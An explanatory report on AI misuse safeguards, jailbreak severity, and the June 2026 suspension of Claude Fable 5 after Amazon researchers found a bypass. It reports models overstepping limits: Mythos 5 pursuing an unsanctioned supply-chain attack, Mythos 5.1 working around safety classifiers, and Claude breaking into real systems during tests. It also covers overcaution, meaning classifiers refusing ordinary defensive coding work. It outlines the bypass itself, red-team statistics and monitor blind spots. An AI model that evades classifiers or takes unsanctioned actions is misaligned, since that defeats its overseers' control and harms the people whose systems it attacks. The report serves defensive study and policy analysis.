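# Responding in proportion when a deployed AI model's misuse safeguards are found broken

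## What misuse safeguards are and what counts as broken

Misuse safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to stop people from using a model for harm, such as breaking into computer systems or building a weapon. Developers need them because some useful knowledge is also dangerous. For example, a model that can find security holes for a company that wants to fix them can also find them for a thief.

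Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their most capable models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The safeguards therefore keep working after release, and people keep looking for ways around them. When someone finds one, the developer has to decide how strongly to respond. The response should keep people from using the bypass to do harm, without taking a useful tool away from those who did nothing wrong. This decision became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide, three days after its release, over a bypass. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

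### The layers around a model

Developers combine several safeguards because each fails in a different way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach using the security term "defence in depth", meaning that no single layer is perfect but together the layers make the model very hard to misuse.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This catches someone who asks outright how to make a bomb, but it does much less against someone who disguises the request. Refusal training was trivial to bypass in the early days of chatbots, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

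Developers then added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. A classifier can catch a disguised request that the model would have gone along with, or a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. Running a good classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic uses two in sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a detector that needs very little computation reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Together, the two refused 0.05% of traffic.

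When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, a less capable fallback model answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. That rate is not directly comparable to one request in 2,000, because a session can hold many requests and Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity, where routine work and attack preparation look alike.

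Access controls screen users rather than individual requests. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described recently expanded verification programmes for applicants. Vetting excludes applicants whose purpose nobody can check, but it does not stop misuse by an approved user who turns out to be dishonest.

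The last safeguard is monitoring after the fact, in which the developer reviews past use for patterns. This can reveal a campaign whose individual requests all looked unremarkable, and it gives the developer grounds to ban an account. Its weakness is that the harm may already have happened.

The meaning of "broken" depends heavily on what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users experience the margin as false positives, or refusals of reasonable requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

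### Three grades of jailbreak

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. Because of the safety margin, a jailbreak can succeed and still yield nothing dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three grades, which are easiest to see in cybersecurity:

- A minor jailbreak gets only into the safety margin. The user might obtain help with debugging the login page of their own website, a request the classifier had blocked out of caution.
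- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, or a few. The user might obtain working attack code for one particular software flaw, and find that the same trick fails on other requests.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with the same technique. The user might ask for attack code, then for ransomware, then for a plan to break into a company's network, and get all of them.

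The hard cases fall between the margin and the plainly harmful core. Searching a program for vulnerabilities is the standard example, since defenders and attackers both do it. In June, Anthropic blocked such requests on Fable 5, though it counts a jailbreak that reaches this ambiguous area as minor. By September, it had changed what it allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, states that anyone may use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. Whether a safeguard is broken therefore depends partly on what the developer has chosen to block, and the developer has an interest in calling a given failure minor.

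"Universal" also has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a technique that consistently works on most of the target questions in one field, such as chemical and biological weapons. CNAS uses it for a technique that works across many different requests, even in unrelated fields. Davies, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the most practical definition in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. There, a technique is universal if someone can use it repeatedly to get accurate help with a harmful process that takes many steps, so a single shocking answer does not qualify.

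A jailbreak also doesn't always give an attacker the model's full capability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two different bypasses, the score fell to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between those two scores suggests that someone will find bypasses that reduce performance less.

People sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak took place. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its June launch, and that Anthropic replied it was not a real jailbreak. Companies and policy researchers have started drafting severity scales because of disputes like this.

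### What a broken safeguard is not

A jailbreak is a way to bypass a model's safeguards. People often confuse it with misuse, which is using the model to cause harm. Researchers regularly find jailbreaks without harming anyone, and a person can misuse a model without a jailbreak if its safeguards never covered the request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which lone actors used models to plan shootings and bombings and states used them for cyberattacks. But a report that a jailbreak exists is not evidence that anyone has used it to cause such harm.

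A jailbreak also differs from a break-in at the company. The person behind a jailbreak uses the same interface as every other customer, and does not get other people's data or the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's classifiers, and changing those classifiers would not affect the stolen copy.

The third problem confused with broken safeguards is a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. In a jailbreak, a person wants the harmful result and works to get it. In October 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others rely on). Misuse safeguards are designed to block bad requests, and in this case there was none. The two problems can overlap, however. Anthropic reported rare cases in which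 Mythos 5.1, during internal use, worked around safety classifiers to finish a task its user had set. Together with some related behaviour, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. No person was attacking the safeguards in these cases, so the remedy lies mostly in training and supervising the model.

### How strong safeguards are in 2026

Misuse safeguards are much stronger than they were, but their strength is very uneven. In December 2025 AISI reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, but that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies reports a jump of that size, from ten minutes to seven hours. He also found that a model's general ability barely predicts its resistance to jailbreaks, explaining under a tenth of the variation.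 Making a model smarter does not by itself make its safeguards robust, so developers have to work on them directly.

The best-documented defence is the two-stage classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026. Anthropic had testers look for a single technique that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if its checklist score was at least half that of an answer from a model with no safeguards. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one technique that worked on more than five of the eight questions and none that worked on all eight. The new system also refused much less ordinary traffic than the older one, which had refused 0.38%.

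Finding only one such technique in 198,000 attempts doesn't establish that the new system is better, though it probably is. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. A finding of no jailbreaks also depends on who did the testing and how much effort they made. According to a footnote, testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme then found several, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

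The January test also covered only one company. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading models. Timm and colleagues put together 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts, and tried them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. They used the random search to estimate what an attacker with their toolkit would spend to find a universal combination.

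| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest. The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, and is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak for the model it refers to. The announcement is less precise than the technical report about the $58 attack on Grok 4.5. It describes the attack as working in every field tested, but Timm and colleagues count no universal jailbreak for that model in biology, even with expert guidance.

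The larger caveat is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model. Its searches found no universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5 either, although CNAS reports that AISI had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have fixed that vulnerability before July. Still, the leaderboard is best read as a measure of how well a model resists low-effort, well-known attacks. Two of the four models did badly on that measure, which also matters for the other two because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok.

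In September Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a narrower claim than having found no jailbreaks. The company had widened the safety margin again because the model was more capable, though it expected fewer accidental blocks than Fable 5 had produced at launch. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them.

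Anthropic thinks making any model fully robust is probably impossible. AISI showed in February 2026 that automated attacks keep finding gaps in even the best-defended systems, so a developer needs a plan for responding when a gap is found.

### The possible responses, and where they stop working

A developer who learns of a jailbreak has five options, and can combine some of them:

- Leave the gap open and watch it, keeping track of who uses the bypass and what they get from it.
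- Patch the safeguard, so that it blocks the known jailbreak while the model stays available.
- Gate capabilities, which means switching off or limiting some of what the model does for everyone or for most users.
- Restrict users, by banning accounts or by admitting only verified groups.
- Suspend the model, taking it offline for everybody, for a time or for good.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early catalogue of such measures, from blocking individual users to full shutdown. They say all of these measures require the developer to still control access to the model, and they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" where the developer has published the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall that version even after publishing a safer one.

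Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be built in before release, and such protection tends to be weak. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that users could undo it in some cases by training the model further.

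Open models also limit how long a response to a jailbreak in a closed model can be effective. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a developer who withdraws a dangerous cyber capability keeps it from attackers only for months, until an open model matches it.

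## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), an early account in Fortune, describes this as a first. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic's posts, government officials, or unnamed people close to one side, so it matters who vouches for each fact.

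### From release to shutdown

Anthropic and the Trump administration were on poor terms before Fable 5 existed. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models, and Anthropic was contesting the label in court.

A second quarrel concerned Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Since April, Anthropic had been giving selected organisations an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026)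 that it had threatened export controls over an organisation with such ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off a global telecom company without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It reported in its launch post that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. People close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it days before the launch, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

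That same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 and found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

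The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without offering details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Amodei, on President Trump's instructions, to say that a letter was coming.

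The letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. The stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether export-control law allows such a requirement.

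The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models remained available.

The government apparently wanted this result. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the rule about foreign nationals was a way to suspend the models for everyone.

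### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's version in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. Senior officials also told Politico that the controls were a last resort, according to Nolan.

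Anthropic's side disputes only part of this. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue. But Politico reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). So Anthropic probably declined to withdraw the model, but it is unclear whether it also declined to work on a fix. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, a fix was not realistic anyway. Security experts told the Financial Times that repairing this type of problem would take weeks.

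Explaining why the government had singled out Anthropic, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this reasoning, the danger of a bypass depends on what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and even a minor bypass matters when the model is the most capable one available for hacking. Anthropic itself had said at launch that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards. But the argument also needs evidence that the reported technique, or a similar one, could unlock those more dangerous abilities, and the officials quoted in the press did not offer any.

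Another reason the government acted was its suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a single unnamed source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was, how it gained access, or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the controls. Nolan, citing Albergotti's article, wrote that the group was suspected of having used Amazon's jailbreak, but the article does not make that connection.

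If the wrong organisation had Mythos, repairing Fable 5's safeguards would not have helped. The remedy would have been to end that organisation's access, which Anthropic may already have done. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later reported that the concern was apparently about a South Korean telecommunications provider. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. If this was the firm Anthropic had cut off some weeks earlier, the alleged link to China is a weak reason for an emergency shutdown on 12 June.

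### Anthropic's case and its comparison tests

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the matter a misunderstanding. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

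The complaint about verbal evidence covers only what the government provided. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and Amazon had shared its findings with the company directly. Anthropic therefore had a good idea of what the bypass was, but it did not have the government's explanation of why this particular bypass threatened national security.

The statement also omitted that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability it had identified. Anthropic disclosed this in its post of 30 June. Working exploit code is more serious than a list of flaws because it is closer to an attack.

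By then Anthropic had checked whether less capable models could do the same work. It reported two results:

- Many weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.
- Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. These were the three above, GPT-5.4, and four other Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

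This is the best evidence for Anthropic's position, because an attacker gains very little by tricking Fable 5 into doing something that Haiku, a small and cheap model, can already do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Its post does not include the prompts, the number of vulnerabilities or how many attempts each model needed. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers happened to obtain, so they are good evidence that the output in the report was harmless but much weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have obtained by pushing the same technique further.

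Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The only source for this verdict is Anthropic's paraphrase, not a published CAISI finding. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough and that the company had to make more. The two accounts are compatible, since safeguards can be very strong in general and still fail against one technique.

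### Were the prompts an attack at all?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, thought the government had misread the report. Anthropic had shared it with her privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with deliberately planted flaws, and gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

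Moussouris argued that these were ordinary defensive requests. People who maintain software need to find a flaw, fix it, and test that the fix works, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for security. A model that refuses such requests is worse at defence. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls cannot restrict, to match many of Fable's and Mythos's abilities within months.

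Moussouris is right that the requests were ordinary, but this does not fully answer the government. Anyone can ask a model to fix code, including someone who does not own it and only wants to find its security flaws. A test that confirms a repair can also demonstrate the original flaw, which may be why Anthropic wrote of exploit code where Moussouris wrote of test scripts. Fable 5 also refused one request and then granted another that revealed much the same information, which was a failure by the standard Anthropic had set for its own safeguard, even if the standard was too strict. Moussouris's account does undermine the idea that Amazon had gained access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

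Moussouris was partly right about the remedy. She had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. In a later post, Moussouris still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold back defenders.

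Dozens of other security professionals agreed with her about the export controls and signed an open letter on 15 June asking the administration to "Free Fable", CyberScoop reported. The letter shows what the profession thought of the response, but it adds little about the bypass, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

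In the first days of talks, officials insisted that Anthropic build guardrails for Fable that could not be bypassed, according to press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan. Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Financial Times that this was widely agreed. She added that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities.

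The experts' answer fits AISI's testing record. If a model may stay online only while nobody can bypass its safeguards, no capable model may stay online. Anthropic made the same point in its 12 June statement, arguing that this standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The argument was correct, although Anthropic benefited from it.

It is unclear how firmly the government held this position. One US official told the Financial Times that patching the reported jailbreak could end the standoff. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without perfect safeguards, the solution might simply be for Anthropic to change its attitude. The eventual agreement did not require perfect safeguards. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that Anthropic admitted does not stop the technique every time, although it said the few answers that get through lack the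 detail an attacker would need.

### The return and its terms

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The talks then resumed and expanded to include the Commerce and Treasury departments, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with a technical background, took a larger role as the discussions became more detailed.

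Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained suspended. Mythos 5 had looser safeguards, but the government had a list of everyone who would be using it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards in dispute.

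On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Some web pages wrongly date the return to 18 or 19 June. Anthropic's posts contradict those dates. Herrera and Nolan also reported on the evening of 18 June that it was still unclear how the models would come back, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted on 27 June that the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed.

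Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) gives the terms of the final letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the three commitments remain undisclosed.

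Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks.

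### What the record does not settle

The most important unknown is whether the government tried a milder response in the hours before the directive. It did if officials spent the morning asking Anthropic to act and the company brushed them off, but not if the first contact was a 90-minute ultimatum. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concerns, whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and whether it had given the company the facts and a chance to respond. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the results of testing other models against the same standard.

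A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say what they found. What the five or more other companies told officials is also unknown. If the government or these companies found separate or broader bypasses, the government had better grounds for acting than Amazon's report alone provides. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but that would not cover anything companies told only the government.

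It is also unclear what satisfied the government about Mythos 5. The new classifier was a fix for Fable 5, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "appropriate safeguards" and progress in the talks, and Axios could not determine how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

The motive is also disputed. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns drove the decision, pointing to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted that the episode vindicated his department's decision to throw the company out. The NSA's earlier push for export controls supports a third explanation, that some officials already wanted tighter control of Mythos-level models and Amazon's report gave them an opportunity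 to act.

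## From a report to a severity rating

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to measure how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. While the model was still offline, CNAS proposed a routine for such cases: receive the report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and assess the risk. Unlike outsiders, the developer can also search its own records for people already using the technique. A mistake at any of these steps can make a bypass look more or less serious than it is.

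### Taking in the report

A report is useful if someone else can reproduce what it describes, which requires the prompts, the answers, the number of attempts and the exact model version. Anthropic pays nothing for reports too vague to reproduce in its general security bug bounty. This rule filters out empty claims, but a warning can be right even when the person giving it won't share the prompts. The verbal evidence that Anthropic says it got from the government in June would not have met this standard.

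Many people who find a jailbreak have nowhere obvious to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. The two models that Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, broke most cheaply in July came from two other developers, Google and xAI. Gleave writes that labs listen to established organisations, but even then they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

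The developer then has to decide whether it wanted to block the request in the first place. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests:

- Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant. Anthropic wants to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use covers what professional testers do when they imitate attackers, such as developing exploits. It also includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic blocks these requests until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users.
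- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests, but blocks a large fraction as its safety margin.
- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and fixing flaws that someone has already identified. Any block here is probably a mistake.

The line between the two middle categories depends on what other models can do, so the developer sometimes can't classify a report until it has tested those models. Some reports fall outside the scheme. For example, Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, because the company publishes them.

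### Reproducing the result and testing variants

A model's answers vary by chance, so one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak proves little. If a technique works once in 20 tries, a tester who makes ten tries has a 60% chance of never seeing it work. The developer may also have changed its classifiers since the report came in, so the tester needs to know which version was running at the time.

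Severity also depends on which model answered. A tester can easily mistake an answer from the weaker fallback model for one from Fable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, reports from the Fable 5.1 system card that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. Those breaks still count as failures, but they gave the attacker only the weaker model's capabilities.

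Once the original prompt works, the tester changes the target, the task and the wording to find out whether the reporter has found one lucky prompt or a general technique. Skipping this step usually makes the rating too low. For example, according to CNAS, AISI had a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. A rating made on the first afternoon would have covered only the single exchanges.

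A tester can underestimate how widely a jailbreak works by giving failed variants too much weight. If 30 randomly chosen variants all fail, nearly one variant in ten could still work, and attackers don't choose at random because they build on whatever came closest last time. A tester can also overestimate a jailbreak by calling it universal after rewriting it heavily for every new target, when each version is really a separate jailbreak that took an expert to build.

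### Comparing other models and tools

A bypass adds little danger if an attacker can get the same result elsewhere, so the tester gives the same task to other models and to ordinary security software. Anthropic did this after the Amazon report and found that even its small Haiku model could reproduce the one exploit.

A comparison between a weak model and a strong one is easy to bias. The weak model can appear to match the strong one if it gets fifty attempts and an expert picks the best. A weak model that lists one real flaw among forty imaginary ones also hasn't matched a model that reports only the real flaw, because the attacker still has to work out which one is real. Testing on old flaws can make weak models look better than they are, since a model may have read about a famous vulnerability in training. New code with planted flaws, which Amazon's researchers also used, avoids that problem,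 though a planted flaw may be simpler than the ones attackers look for.

It is harder to decide what counts as already available to an attacker. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 is very cheap to jailbreak. If the tester counts what a jailbroken Grok can do, poor safeguards at xAI lower the severity of a bypass at every other company. This is the right way to count when the question is how much an attacker gains from this particular bypass, provided that someone has checked that Grok can do the task, even though it seems unfair. A low rating may therefore reflect poor safeguards elsewhere in the industry rather than good work by the developer.

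### Searching the logs for real use

The developer searches stored conversations for signs of the bypass technique and for the kind of output it produces. This can show whether anyone is already using the bypass.

Anthropic now has Claude do some of this work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess the conversation after each answer. Claude reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

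The 78% was measured against another classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both systems missed. A prompt that fools Claude into answering might also fool it when it assesses the answer. And when misuse is rare, a 1% error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million conversations are harmful. The system would catch about 780 of them, along with roughly 100,000 harmless ones, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. Reviewers therefore rely heavily on the priority score, because they can't read 100,000 conversations quickly. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is a reason to doubt any earlier search that found nothing.

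A developer also can't search conversations it didn't store. Anthropic doesn't store conversations from business customers with zero-retention terms. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November the company released a test version of a tool for these customers, which looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

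Searchers can also look in the wrong place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during safety tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, where Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for review, and found nothing else as serious. No user had jailbroken anything in these cases, but a search for uses of a bypass can miss incidents in the same way, so the reliability of a developer's statement that nobody has used one depends on where it searched.

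### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Someone then has to use this evidence to judge how severe the jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm.

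| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Works on many different ones |
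| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is public or very easy to find |

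Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak might need a very patient prompter and still produce something that a professional hacker could not have made alone.

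The rater adds up the four scores and uses a table to convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

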